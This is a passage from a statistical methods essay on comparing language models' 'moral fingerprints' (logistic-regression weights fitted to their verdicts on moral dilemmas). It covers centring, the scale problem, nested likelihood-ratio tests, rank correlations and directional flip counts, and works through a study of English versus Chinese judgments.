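After collecting verdicts, a researcher looks for the intercept and weights that best reproduce them. Li and colleagues call these numbers a model's moral fingerprint. A difference between two fingerprints can come from a new threshold or new priorities, but it can also come from how the researcher scored the cases or from influences the researcher never scored.

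### From verdicts to weights

The researcher first scores every case on every consideration. In a factorial design this is easy, because the researcher wrote the considerations into the cases. With natural cases, a rater has to read each one and assign the scores. Li and colleagues had five language models rate each story from −2 to +2 on six considerations, including care, loyalty and purity, and used the median rating.

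Logistic regression then finds the intercept and weights under which the actual verdicts are most probable. Suppose a candidate formula gives a case an 82% chance of condemnation. The case adds ln 0.82 (about −0.2) to a total if the model condemned it, and ln 0.18 (about −1.7) if it did not. The total over all cases is the log-likelihood, and the best formula has the log-likelihood closest to zero.

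The researcher does this for each version of the model using the same case scores, because rescoring the cases could change the fingerprint even if the model hadn't changed.

### The intercept depends on where zero is

The intercept describes a case that scores zero on everything, such as the innocent act in the earlier example. Many real tests contain no such case, so their intercepts are extrapolations.

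Suppose a researcher scores harm from 0 to 4, and the average test case scores 3. The fitted formula is −2 + 1h before an update and −5 + 2h afterwards, where h is the harm score. Both formulas give 1 for the average case, so the model is no more lenient on it than before, even though the intercept's fall of 3 looks like a huge increase in leniency. The updated model is harsher on the worst cases and more lenient on the mild ones.

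Centring makes this visible. The researcher subtracts the average, 3, from every harm score before fitting, so that zero now means a case of average harm. The formulas become 1 + 1h′ and 1 + 2h′, with identical intercepts. In general:

centred intercept = original intercept + the sum of (weight × average score)

The weights don't change. The researcher has to subtract the same averages for both versions, because using different ones would shift the intercept artificially.

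Centring gives the intercept a more useful meaning, but its value still depends on which cases the researcher chose. If another researcher's cases averaged 2 for harm, the same two formulas would give centred intercepts of 0 and −1, and the updated model would look more lenient. When the weights differ, whether the model has become stricter depends on the case. If the weights are the same, the difference between the intercepts is the same wherever zero is set, and the researcher can safely call it a shifted threshold.

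### The scale problem

Weights are also hard to compare, for a less obvious reason. Suppose the model condemns an act when an underlying severity y is above zero:

y = α₀ + α₁H + α₂D + σε

The α's are the effects of the considerations on severity. The term ε stands for everything else that affects the verdict, and σ (sigma) is how large that part is. A verdict shows only whether y is above zero, and dividing the whole equation by σ doesn't change whether it is. So the regression estimates α₁/σ rather than α₁ itself, and likewise α₀/σ and α₂/σ.

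If two versions of a model have the same α's but the second has twice the unexplained variation, every number in the second fingerprint will be half as large, as in the earlier example of a less decisive model. The fall in the weight for harm from 2 to 1 would then not mean that the model now treated harm as less important.

With a language model, unexplained variation comes from randomness in how the model generates its answers and from content in the cases that the researcher didn't score. Unscored content matters even if the model always gives the same answer to the same case. Li and colleagues set their models to answer deterministically, so the unexplained variation in their fingerprints should come almost entirely from unscored content in the stories. It is probably large. On stories held back from the fitting, their regressions ranked a condemned story above an acquitted one about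 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A third consideration can show how much this matters. Suppose half of the acts followed a provocation and half did not, regardless of whether they were harmful or disloyal. The original model ignores this. The updated model keeps its intercept and its weights for harm and disloyalty, but subtracts 2 from the score of a provoked act and adds 2 to the score of an unprovoked one. A researcher who didn't score provocation would average over the two kinds of act and obtain this fingerprint:

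−0.73 + 0.94H + 0.51D

This is almost the same as halving every number. The model seems less decisive, even though its response to harm and disloyalty is unchanged and its answers may be perfectly consistent. Leaving out a consideration that is uncorrelated with the others biases their weights in logistic regression, though not in ordinary linear regression.

Marketing researchers met the same problem when they compared what different groups of customers want. They often use multinomial logit, which extends logistic regression to choices among several products. Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison*, pointed out that two groups with identical preferences will have different weights if one group's choices are noisier. They proposed a test that allows for this difference in noise, called a difference in scale, before comparing the weights.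 According to *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, some researchers argue that much of the apparent variety in consumers' tastes is only variation in scale.

*Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999) brought the problem to sociologists' attention with data on 301 male and 177 female biochemists. An ordinary comparison implied that each published article raised a man's odds of promotion by about 8% and a woman's by about 4%, as if universities gave women less credit for each one. But the women's weights were 25 to 86% of the men's on every variable. Allison suggested that women's careers at the time may have varied more in ways the data did not record, which would shrink all their weights together.

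Ratios within a fingerprint avoid the problem because σ cancels. The weight of harm divided by the weight of disloyalty is 2 in both the original fingerprint and the halved one. The threshold divided by the weight of harm is 0.75 in both, so it takes three-quarters of a unit of harm to reach condemnation. But a ratio is reliable only if the weight in the denominator is well away from zero. If that weight is estimated at 0.05 but could easily be −0.05, the ratio is meaningless.

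### Does the scale problem matter?

Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, accept the mathematics but think most researchers needn't worry about it. In their view, the scale matters only to researchers interested in the hidden quantity y, and most users of logistic regression are interested in the yes-or-no outcome. They looked at 84 articles that analysed such outcomes and cited the literature on the problem. None explicitly distinguished the outcome from a hidden quantity behind it, and such a quantity was arguably of interest in only 17%.

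Their argument applies to some audits of language models. A company that wants to know how often its moderation system will remove harmful comments after an update needs only the probabilities, regardless of whether noise or new priorities changed them. But the claim that a model now cares less about harm is about the priorities behind its verdicts, so the scale problem applies in full.

Kuha and Mills recommend that people who do care about the hidden quantity measure it better by asking several questions about it. A researcher could ask whether an act is wrong, whether it deserves blame and whether the person should apologise. At least two of the questions must work the same way in both versions. Graded ratings like those Huang collected would also help, because they show how far the answers scatter around the formula. But a model may use the rating scale differently after an update, which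 is a form of response shift.

Long and Mustillo (2018), in *Using predictions and marginal effects to compare groups in regression models*, prefer to compare probabilities. The predicted probability for a given case doesn't depend on σ, so researchers can compare how much a consideration changes that probability in each group. These changes, called marginal effects, again mix the threshold with the weights. In the original example, harm raises the probability of condemning a loyal act from 18% to 62%, or 44 percentage points. After the threshold rises, harm raises it from 8% to 38%, only 30 points, although the weight of harm is still 2. Marginal effects are therefore a poor way to find out what changed in the model, though they describe well what users will experience.

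### Four nested models

A better approach is to fit a series of increasingly flexible formulas to the pooled verdicts from both versions and see how much flexibility the data require. Let G be 0 for verdicts from before the update and 1 for verdicts from after it. The third formula in the series is:

z = (a + cG + b₁H + b₂D)(1 + δG)

The number c allows the severity to change, and δ (delta) stretches or shrinks everything by a common factor. Setting δ to zero gives the second formula, and setting both to zero gives the first. The fourth formula drops the common factor and gives each version its own intercept and weights. The table shows how many numbers each formula needs when there are k considerations.

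| Formula | What may differ between versions | Numbers to estimate | Conclusion if it fits clearly better than the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything equal | Nothing | k + 1 | – |
| Intercept free | Intercept | k + 2 | Overall severity seems to have changed |
| Intercept and common scale free | Intercept, and one multiplier for all the weights | k + 3 | Decisiveness has changed |
| All weights free | Intercept and every weight | 2k + 2 | Relative weights have changed |

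A more flexible formula always fits at least as well, so the likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The test statistic is twice the difference between the two formulas' log-likelihoods. If the extra flexibility is unnecessary, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution. With one extra number to estimate, it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. With four extra numbers, the 5% cutoff is 9.49.

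Allison's data on promotions show why the third formula is important. With only the intercept free, the log-likelihood was −838.53. Freeing the common scale raised it to −836.28, a significant improvement (statistic 4.5). Freeing all the weights raised it to −832.73, but this further improvement was not significant (statistic 7.1 with four extra numbers, p = 0.13). So a difference in scale was enough to explain the gap between men and women. A researcher who skipped the third formula and compared the second directly with the fourth would have obtained a statistic of 11.6 with five extra numbers, which is just significant (p ≈ 0.04), and might have concluded that the weights themselves differed.

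The fourth formula needs no special software, because fitting each version separately and adding the two log-likelihoods gives the same result. The manual for the statistics program Stata covers such sums in its instructions for the likelihood-ratio test. Ordinary programs can't fit the third formula directly, but Allison shows that a researcher can do it by running an ordinary regression for each of many values of δ and keeping the best fit. Perception researchers use a similar series of tests. The demonstration in Palamedes Toolbox's *Likelihood ratio test* checks separately whether two conditions differ in threshold and whether they differ in slope, which corresponds to decisiveness.

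A loss of decisiveness can raise the condemnation rate, as it did in the test made up mostly of innocent acts. The second formula will then fit better than the first, and a researcher who stopped there would wrongly report a lower threshold. To avoid this, the researcher should free the scale and then test the intercept again by comparing the third formula with a version in which c is zero. For the halved model, c is zero because −0.75 is exactly half of −1.5.

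At least two considerations are necessary. With only one, the third and fourth formulas are the same, so no test can tell a change in that consideration's weight from a change in scale.

In the harm and disloyalty example, the first three formulas fit the verdicts equally badly after the weights are swapped, and only the fourth reproduces them. If each version gives one independent verdict per case and the four combinations are equally common, about 130 cases per version give an 80% chance of detecting the swap. Detecting smaller changes takes many more cases.

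### Which weight changed?

If the fourth formula wins, the researcher knows that the relative weights have changed, but not necessarily which ones. Suppose the weights for harm and disloyalty go from 2 and 1 to 2 and 2. Disloyalty may now count twice as much, or it may count the same as before while harm counts half as much and the model is twice as decisive. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, so the data show only that the ratio of the weights has gone from 2:1 to 1:1.

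Allison proposed testing one weight at a time while assuming that the others are equal in both groups. Long and Mustillo found that the choice of which weights to assume equal affects the result and sometimes leads to conflicting conclusions. Kuha and Mills similarly argue that such tests only move the assumption from one part of the formula to another. This limitation matters less for claims about priorities, because the change in the ratio of the weights is itself the finding. A researcher can safely say that harm no longer outweighs loyalty, but needs further evidence to say that the model gives harm less weight than before.

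Allison points out that the tests also can't detect a change that multiplies every true effect by the same factor, because the common scale absorbs it. Such a change leaves the priority order intact.

### The same cases, judged twice

The standard tests assume that all the verdicts are independent, but they aren't, because both versions judge the same cases. Anything in a story that the researcher didn't score, such as a sympathetic narrator, will probably influence both verdicts on that story.

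When both versions judge the same cases, standard errors that treat the verdicts as independent can be wrong in either direction. For weights estimated from the pooled verdicts, they are too small, because 850 cases judged twice do not provide 1,700 independent pieces of evidence. For the change in a weight between versions, they tend to be too large, because peculiarities of the cases affect both fingerprints and partly cancel. If each weight has a standard error of 0.07, the difference between two independent estimates has a standard error of about 0.10. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 0.07.

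One remedy is to resample whole cases, as Kaplan did with questions and Huang with dilemmas. The computer draws cases at random with replacement, keeping both verdicts on each case together, then refits the formulas, and repeats this a few thousand times. The spread of any quantity across the refits, including the change in a ratio, gives its standard error. Another remedy is a mixed-effects regression, which gives every case its own adjustment to the intercept. For the same reason, the chi-squared limits in the likelihood-ratio tests are only approximate, so a researcher shouldn't rely on a result that barely passes them.

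### How precise the weights are

A simple formula gives the approximate standard error of a weight before anyone collects data:

standard error ≈ 1/√(n × p(1 − p) × variance of the score)

Here n is the number of cases and p is the proportion that the model condemns. Li and colleagues' English-language collection has 847 stories, and the models condemned 39.6% of them on average. If the researcher rescales each score to have a variance of 1, the standard error is 1/√(847 × 0.396 × 0.604), or 0.070. Some conditions produced only 762 valid verdicts, which raises the standard error to 0.074. The formula assumes that the considerations are uncorrelated and that none has a very strong effect, so 0.07 to 0.08 is a realistic range.

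A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 0.15 on either side of each weight, so the true order of two weights estimated at 0.30 and 0.20 could easily be reversed. If the estimates are independent, a comparison of two versions has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 0.28 in one weight, by the rule of 2.8 standard errors that Kaplan used.

The formula also implies that standard errors are larger when a consideration varies little across the cases. If its score has a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the standard error of its coefficient doubles, just as it would with a quarter of the cases. Standard errors are also about 1.6 times as large for a model that condemns 10% of cases as for one that condemns 40%. Finding cases that vary more and lie closer to the model's threshold can therefore take less work than finding more cases.

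### When considerations overlap or interact

Correlated scores reduce the precision of comparisons between weights more than the precision of each weight. If harm and disloyalty tend to occur together, an estimate that is too high for harm will tend to be too low for disloyalty, so the errors add up in the difference between them. With uncorrelated scores and a standard error of about 0.07 per weight, the difference between two weights has a standard error of 0.10. This rises to 0.14 when the scores have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.22 when the correlation is 0.8.

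A single score can also cover two considerations. Li and colleagues noticed that the weight for authority varied unexpectedly between their two collections of stories. One is mainly about family conflicts, such as those over parents' rules, and the other is mainly about institutions such as workplaces. When they split authority into a family score and an institutional score, the variation between the collections fell. The split hardly improved the predictions, raising ranking accuracy from 76.4% to 76.8% in the English condition, so the stronger reason for it is the difference between the stories. Without the split, a researcher could have mistaken a difference in subject matter for a difference in how much the models respect authority.

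The formulas so far also assume that the effects of considerations simply add up. Li and colleagues chose this form deliberately because it makes the weights easy to interpret. But suppose an update makes the model ignore disloyalty unless it also causes harm:

z = −1.5 + 2H + 0D + 2HD

The last term, an interaction, is 2 when both considerations are present and 0 otherwise. If a researcher uses the four combinations equally often and fits the additive formula anyway, the result is roughly −2.1 + 2.9H + 1.0D. The weight for disloyalty is the same as before the update, even though harmless disloyalty no longer affects the model's judgments. The weight for harm has risen, so the researcher would report the wrong change. In a test with few harmful acts, the fitted weight for disloyalty would be close to zero.

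Adding the product HD to the regression solves this, if the design includes enough cases of each combination. The weight for D then describes the effect of disloyalty when the harm score is zero, so centring matters for the weights as well as the intercept. Seven considerations give 21 possible pairs, and testing them all raises the risk of false positives, so it is better to choose a few plausible interactions in advance.

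### The direction of a fingerprint

Cosine similarity summarizes how similar two fingerprints are in one number, which is useful when they have many weights. If we treat each fingerprint's weights as the coordinates of an arrow, a change of scale changes the arrow's length, and a change in relative weights rotates it. Cosine similarity measures only the rotation. It is the sum of the products of corresponding weights, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

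The original weights (2, 1) and the halved weights (1, 0.5) have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. The original and swapped weights (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of (2×1 + 1×2)/(√5 × √5), or 0.8, even though the priorities are completely reversed. The cosine can't fall below zero when all the weights are positive, so a value of 0.8 isn't good evidence that the priorities are similar.

In *XChoice*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this measure to compare language models with people on a non-moral question. They described 4,307 participants in the American Time Use Survey to five models released in 2024 and 2025, and asked how each person would divide a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and other activities. They then estimated how much each characteristic, such as age or income, shifted time towards each activity, separately for the models' answers and for people's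 actual days. Because the answers are amounts of time rather than yes or no, they fitted the formula by least squares, which largely avoids the scale problem.

Claude 3.7 was the most similar to people, with a cosine of 0.78 for work. Qwen-2.5 had negative cosines for all three main activities. Qi and colleagues also report the average absolute difference between a model's weights and people's, which depends on the size of the weights as well as their direction. It ranged from 0.094 for Claude 3.7 to 0.189 for Qwen-2.5. The two measures gave broadly the same ranking, but they can disagree, because a model whose weights were all half as large as people's would have a cosine of 1 and still show an average difference above zero.

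The cosine depends heavily on whether the intercept is included. For Claude 3.7, it is 0.78 without the intercept, but the published estimates give only 0.29 with it, because the intercept is much larger than the other coefficients and differs greatly between Claude and people. Leaving it out is right for comparing priorities, since a shifted threshold would otherwise look like reordered priorities.

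Poorly estimated weights can distort the cosine even more. For work, the published estimates give Qwen-2.5 a cosine of about −0.24. Two of the ten weights are for Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, and the sample included only about 34 and 8 people from these groups. Without those two weights, the cosine is +0.54, so the negative similarity comes entirely from them. Qi and colleagues attribute it to systematic differences in how the model weighs characteristics, although they recognise that the two estimates are unreliable and omit them from their main charts.

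In the survey, having a spouse at home went with less time for work, leisure and sleep relative to other activities. GPT-4o's weight for marriage was close to zero for work and sleep, and Qi and colleagues conclude that the models have different priorities for married people. But their published prompt template gives the person's sex, age, race, education and income, and doesn't mention marriage. If the models received only that information, marriage could not have affected their answers, and the small weights are not evidence about their priorities.

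Qi and colleagues used one minus the cosine to check whether their method's weights rotated. They slightly altered the mix of people in the sample and refitted the weights, which ideally should not change. When they replaced some white participants with Asian ones, the measure was 0.011 for their method and 0.188 for ordinary linear regression. Their method was also more stable in the three other tests. This is evidence that a formula suited to the task gives steadier weights, but small changes to one survey can't show that the weights would stay stable on a very different set of cases.

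Random error alone also lowers the cosine, because it shifts each measured fingerprint in a different direction even if the model hasn't changed. If a fingerprint has seven weights, a length of 0.6 and a standard error of 0.07 for each weight, two independent measurements of the same model would have a cosine of about 0.91. A shorter fingerprint with the same standard errors would give a lower cosine. A researcher who finds a cosine of 0.9 between two versions therefore has little reason to suspect new priorities unless repeated measurements of a single version give clearly higher cosines.

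## Checking the order of priorities and the direction of flips

Two checks for changed priorities are simpler than comparing whole fingerprints. A researcher can rank the considerations by weight in each version of the model and check whether the order is the same. A researcher can also count the verdicts that flipped in each direction, which requires no weights.

### Spearman's rank correlation

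Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), measures how closely two rankings agree. The researcher ranks the considerations from the largest weight to the smallest in each version, then finds the difference d between each consideration's two ranks. With n considerations and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. For seven considerations, the number in Li and colleagues' fingerprints, the formula becomes:

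ρ = 1 − (sum of d²)/56

A shifted threshold can't affect ρ because the intercept isn't ranked. A loss of decisiveness can't affect it either, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change their order. This makes ρ useful, since both changes complicate other comparisons. In the harm and disloyalty example, ρ is 1 between the original and halved weights. It is −1 between the original and swapped weights, although their cosine similarity was still 0.8.

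### What a high correlation can hide

If two neighbours in a list of seven swap places, each moves by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 0.964. ρ is the same whether the swap is between first and second or between sixth and seventh. If the first and third considerations change places, the sum is 8 and ρ is 0.857. If the first drops to last, it moves six places and the other six each move up one, so the sum is 42 and ρ is 0.25.

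Therefore, ρ can be 0.96 even when harm is no longer the model's first priority, which is probably the change an auditor most wants to know about.

This happens in practice when researchers rank prompts. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts by how accurately three small models answered questions with them, and repeated the ranking on five random samples of questions. For Phi-3-mini on samples of 200 maths problems, the average ρ between two samples was 0.906, but only two of the ten pairs of samples had the same prompt in first place. For Mistral-7B, doubling the samples from 100 problems to 200 raised ρ from 0.81 to 0.88, but the number of pairs with the same best prompt fell from six to two. These counts are rough because they come from only five samples. A plausible explanation is that the bad prompts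 did badly every time, which kept ρ high, while the good ones were so close that their order kept changing.

A weight can also change a lot without changing the order of priorities. Suppose harm has a weight of 2, disloyalty 0.5 and unfairness 0.4, with four other considerations below them, and an update cuts the weight of harm to 0.6. The order is the same, so ρ is 1. But the model used to treat a harmful act as worse than one that was both disloyal and unfair (2 against 0.9), and it now treats the harmful act as less bad (0.6 against 0.9).

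Whether two weights change order depends partly on the units. If the weight on harm falls from 2 to 1.5 and the weight on disloyalty stays at 1, harm remains first. If the researcher had scored disloyalty on a coarser scale, and its weight were 1.6, the same update would have reversed the order. The researcher should choose the units before seeing the weights, for example by giving every score the same variance, and use them for both versions.

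When some weights are negative, a researcher can rank the weights either as signed numbers or by size. In Li and colleagues' English condition, Claude's weights include −1.02 for care, +0.19 for family authority and −0.10 for purity. The weight for care is negative because the score records how far the narrator acted out of care, and the model is more forgiving when they did. Among these three, care ranks last by signed number and first by size. Size is closer to what people mean by a priority, but ranking by size hides reversals. If the weight for family authority changed from +0.15 to −0.15, respecting a parent's rules would count in the narrator's favour instead of against them, but the ranking by size would stay the same. A ranking by size should come with a list of any signs that changed.

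### The wrong significance test

Statistical software usually reports a p-value with ρ. The p-value is for testing whether the two rankings are unrelated, but nobody expects that of two versions of one model. With seven considerations, a ρ of 0.786 is significant at the 5% level. Harm could drop from first place to fourth while the others keep their order, and ρ would still be 0.786.

It is more useful to compare ρ with its value when nothing important has changed than with zero. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B compare 15 countries in pairs on traits such as beauty, then ranked the countries by wins minus losses. The average ρ was 0.985 when the researchers only reworded the questions, and 0.924 on subjective traits when they changed the context in which the model was working. Both numbers are far from zero, but countries moved about one place on average between contexts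 and only a third of a place after rewording. Comparing 0.924 with the rewording baseline shows a real effect of context, which a test against zero could not have shown.

For moral weights, the baseline may be much lower than 0.985. Suppose seven weights are 0.1 apart and each has a standard error of 0.07, roughly the precision 850 cases provide. The difference between two neighbours then has a standard error of 0.10, so each neighbouring pair comes out in the wrong order about 16% of the time. The ρ between two independent measurements of an unchanged model would average about 0.92, and the top priority would differ between them more than a quarter of the time.

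### How certain is each rank?

Since close weights make ranks unstable, each rank should have its own interval. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to build one from the differences between estimates. To find harm's possible ranks, the researcher calculates an interval for the difference between harm's weight and each other consideration's, wide enough that all the intervals together contain the true differences 95% of the time. Harm can rank no higher than third if two other weights are clearly larger, and it can't be last if one is clearly smaller.

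In the example with weights 0.1 apart, two weights have to differ by about 0.25 before one is clearly larger. If the estimates are 0.6, 0.5 and so on down to 0, the top consideration could rank anywhere from first to third, and the middle one anywhere from second to sixth.

A more obvious method is to resample the cases, rank the weights each time, and report the range that covers 95% of the ranks. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that this can fail when weights are tied or nearly tied. Suppose harm and loyalty truly have equal weights, but harm happens to be ahead by 1.5 standard errors in the data. The resamples are drawn from those data, so harm comes first in about 93% of them. Adding cases doesn't solve the problem, because the standard error shrinks along with the accidental lead. Hall and Miller show that drawing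 much smaller resamples can help, though the researcher then has to choose their size. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) found in simulations that joint intervals from the ordinary method were too short unless the true values were very far apart, and advises against them. Resampling is still a good way to estimate the standard errors of the differences for use in Chetverikov and colleagues' method.

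The same caution applies to the simplest summary, the share of resamples in which one weight exceeds another. If harm has a weight of 0.30 and loyalty 0.20, and the difference has a standard error of 0.10, harm is ahead in about 84% of resamples. Reading this as an 84% probability that harm matters more to the model is common but risky, because two equal weights would produce a share at least that lopsided, in either direction, nearly a third of the time. A claim that an update reversed the two priorities should rest on harm being clearly ahead before the update and clearly behind after it.

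### Measures that favour the top of the list

Henzgen and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Weighting by Tying*, point out that standard rank correlations, including Kendall's τ (tau), weight every position equally. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Several other measures give more weight to the top positions.

One is the top-down correlation, which Iman and Conover proposed in 1987. According to the documentation of the software company WaveMetrics, it replaces each rank i with a score, 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n. With seven considerations, the scores are 2.59 for first place, 1.59 for second and 1.09 for third, falling to 0.14 for last. The correlation is then:

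(sum of the products of the paired scores − n)/(n − score for first place)

| Change among seven considerations | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Top-down correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth and seventh swap | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| First and second swap | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| First and third swap | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| First drops to last | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

Only the top-down correlation distinguishes the first two rows. It is also more sensitive to chance changes in the top ranks. If the two largest weights are nearly equal, an unchanged model will often score 0.77, so a baseline is even more important for this measure than for ρ.

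Rank-biased overlap is another option. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, describe its use for comparing search engines, whose lists of results may share only some items. It looks at how many items two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, and gives each further step less influence. *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) gives the formula:

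(1 − p) × the sum over depths d of p^(d−1) × (share of the top d items that the lists have in common)

If two otherwise identical rankings swap first and second place, they differ only at depth one, and their rank-biased overlap falls from 1 to p. The same swap therefore scores 0.9 or 0.5 depending on which of those values the researcher chose for p, so the score means little unless p was fixed in advance. Weighted versions of Kendall's τ similarly require the researcher to choose a weighting. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) compared several and found that one stayed too close to the ordinary τ to add much, while another differed from it too much.

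With only seven considerations, I would rather see the two rankings themselves, with an interval for each rank, than any of these summaries.

### Counting flips by direction

One check uses only the model's verdicts, without any weights. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same case, and an update raises its threshold without changing anything else. Some acts that it used to condemn now fall short of the threshold, but no act that it used to acquit can now exceed it. Every flip therefore goes from condemnation to acquittal, so the flip rate equals the fall in the condemnation rate.

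Let b be the share of cases that the model condemned before the update and acquits after it, and let c be the share that it acquitted before and condemns now. Then:

flip rate = b + c

net change in the condemnation rate = c − b

A researcher who knows only the flip rate and the two condemnation rates can recover both directions:

b = (flip rate − net change)/2

c = (flip rate + net change)/2

Suppose the condemnation rate on 1,000 cases falls from 40% to 34%, and 16% of verdicts flip. Then 11% of verdicts flipped from condemnation to acquittal (b) and 5% flipped the other way (c). A higher threshold can't explain the 50 cases in which the model became harsher. Those must come from random variation, a different reading of the cases or different weights on the values involved, which may also account for some of the 110 flips towards acquittal.

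The check works for any model that condemns an act when some measure of its badness exceeds a threshold. It doesn't require the considerations to be scored correctly or their effects to be additive. In the harm and disloyalty example, swapping the weights flips one verdict in each direction, so the flip rate is 50% and the net change is zero.

But the check can only rule out a pure threshold change, not confirm one. If the weight of harm falls from 2 to 1 and nothing else changes, the model stops condemning acts that are only harmful, and the other three verdicts stay the same. Lowering the intercept by 1 instead produces the same four verdicts. If a model stops detecting disloyalty, its verdicts will also flip only towards acquittal, as long as disloyalty had counted against the people in the cases. To tell these changes apart, the researcher has to look at which cases flipped or go back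 to the weights.

### McNemar's test and Guttman scales

McNemar's test also starts from the two kinds of flip. Its statistic, using the numbers of cases instead of shares, is:

(b − c)²/(b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In the example, the statistic is (110 − 50)²/160, or 22.5, so the condemnation rate has clearly changed. But the test only checks whether the two kinds of flip are equally common. If 80 verdicts had flipped each way, the statistic would be zero even though 160 verdicts had changed, so a result near zero doesn't show that the model is stable. Even when the result is significant, something besides the threshold may have changed.

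The idea that flips should run one way is closer to a Guttman scale, a set of test questions ordered so that anyone who gets a hard one right also gets all the easier ones right. Here the cases correspond to the questions and the model versions to the people. If only the threshold differs, a stricter version must condemn every case that a more lenient one condemns. The check is therefore more demanding with more than two versions or conditions. Four of them can produce 16 patterns of verdicts on a case, but only five of these fit a difference in threshold alone.

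### When answers are partly random

Randomness produces flips in both directions even if only the threshold has moved. With one random answer per case, lowering the intercept from −1.5 to −2.5 in the four-case example flips 29% of verdicts towards acquittal and 11% towards condemnation.

If an update only raises the threshold, the expected share of these contrary flips is at most half the noise floor, which is the share of verdicts that differ between two rounds with the old version. Let p be the probability that the model condemns a case before the update and q the probability afterwards. If the threshold has risen, q is no higher than p. The chance of an acquittal followed by a condemnation is (1 − p)q, which can't exceed (1 − p)p, half the chance that two answers from the old version differ. In the four-case example, the noise floor is 38%, so the limit is 19%, and the actual 11% is well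 below it. If the noise floor for the model with 1,000 cases were only 4%, the limit would be about 20 contrary flips, and 50 would be strong evidence of something besides a threshold change.

If the researcher poses each case many times, they can compare probabilities instead. As in the four-case example, a higher threshold lowers every probability, swapped weights raise some and lower others, and a loss of decisiveness moves them all towards 50%.

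A flip is weak evidence of real change when the model's original probability was near 50%. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared each model's flip rate with the share of cases in which its original probability was between 40% and 60%. Models with more of these borderline cases generally flipped more. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few borderline cases but still reversed many judgments when the researchers added emotional details or consequences. Chance alone is unlikely to explain those reversals, though the added details may have given the models good reason to change their verdicts.

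*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) sorts flips by direction, using everyday disputes from Reddit. Small edits, such as changing the weather in a story, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about equally in both directions. Running an unchanged question three times produced different verdicts in 4 to 13% of cases, depending on the model, so the flips from small edits look like noise.

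Changing how the models were asked for a verdict had a much more one-sided effect. Depending on the version, four models explained themselves before judging, received the instructions in a different part of the prompt, or received the story with no instructions. In 1,715 of the 4,026 resulting flips, the model cleared a narrator it had blamed, and in 395 it blamed a narrator it had cleared. The other 1,916 changed the verdict without changing whether the narrator was at fault, for example by blaming everyone involved instead of the narrator alone.

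The ratio of more than four to one suggests greater leniency, and noise could explain many of the 395 contrary flips, which make up only 2.7% of the 14,400 evaluations. The total also pools four models and three changes to the prompt, so a threshold that rose in one condition and fell in another would produce flips both ways. But the apparent leniency may come from the models doing a different task rather than from a higher threshold. Without instructions, they blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, down from 38.2%, and gave no verdict in 21% of replies to the unedited stories. Many of these replies offered support and practical advice.

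## A worked case: the same dilemmas in English and Chinese

Li and colleagues used fingerprints, rank correlations and flip counts to find out why language models judge the same dilemma differently in English and Chinese. They concluded that the language changes how harshly models judge but mostly doesn't change their priorities. Their published figures support this conclusion well for Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and less well for the other eight models they studied most closely.

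### Two sets of stories and four combinations of languages

The first set has 847 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Reddit users blamed the narrator in 53.6% of these stories. The second set has 1,048 dilemmas from CMoralEval, a Chinese multiple-choice test. Li and colleagues rewrote these dilemmas as first-person stories in the style of the Reddit posts. According to the original Chinese answers, the narrator is at fault in half of them. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit stories into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese stories into English.

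Simply comparing English with Chinese changes both the language of the story and the language in which the model reasons about it. Li and colleagues varied the two separately, which gave four combinations. To set the reasoning language, they told the model, for example, that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese.

The study tested 13 models from 2025, and nine completed all four combinations. The other four judged the stories only with everything in English or everything in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini did not reason in Chinese when told to, and Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick produce no separate reasoning.

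Nearly all the models were more lenient than people. On average, the models blamed the narrator in 39.6% of the Reddit stories and 29.7% of the Chinese ones. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) had already found this leniency in five models on the same Reddit posts.

### Scoring the stories by moral foundations

To fit fingerprints, Li and colleagues needed a list of considerations, and they took it from Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt and Joseph introduced in 2004. According to *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, the theory holds that all people share a set of moral domains but cultures differ in how much importance they give to each.

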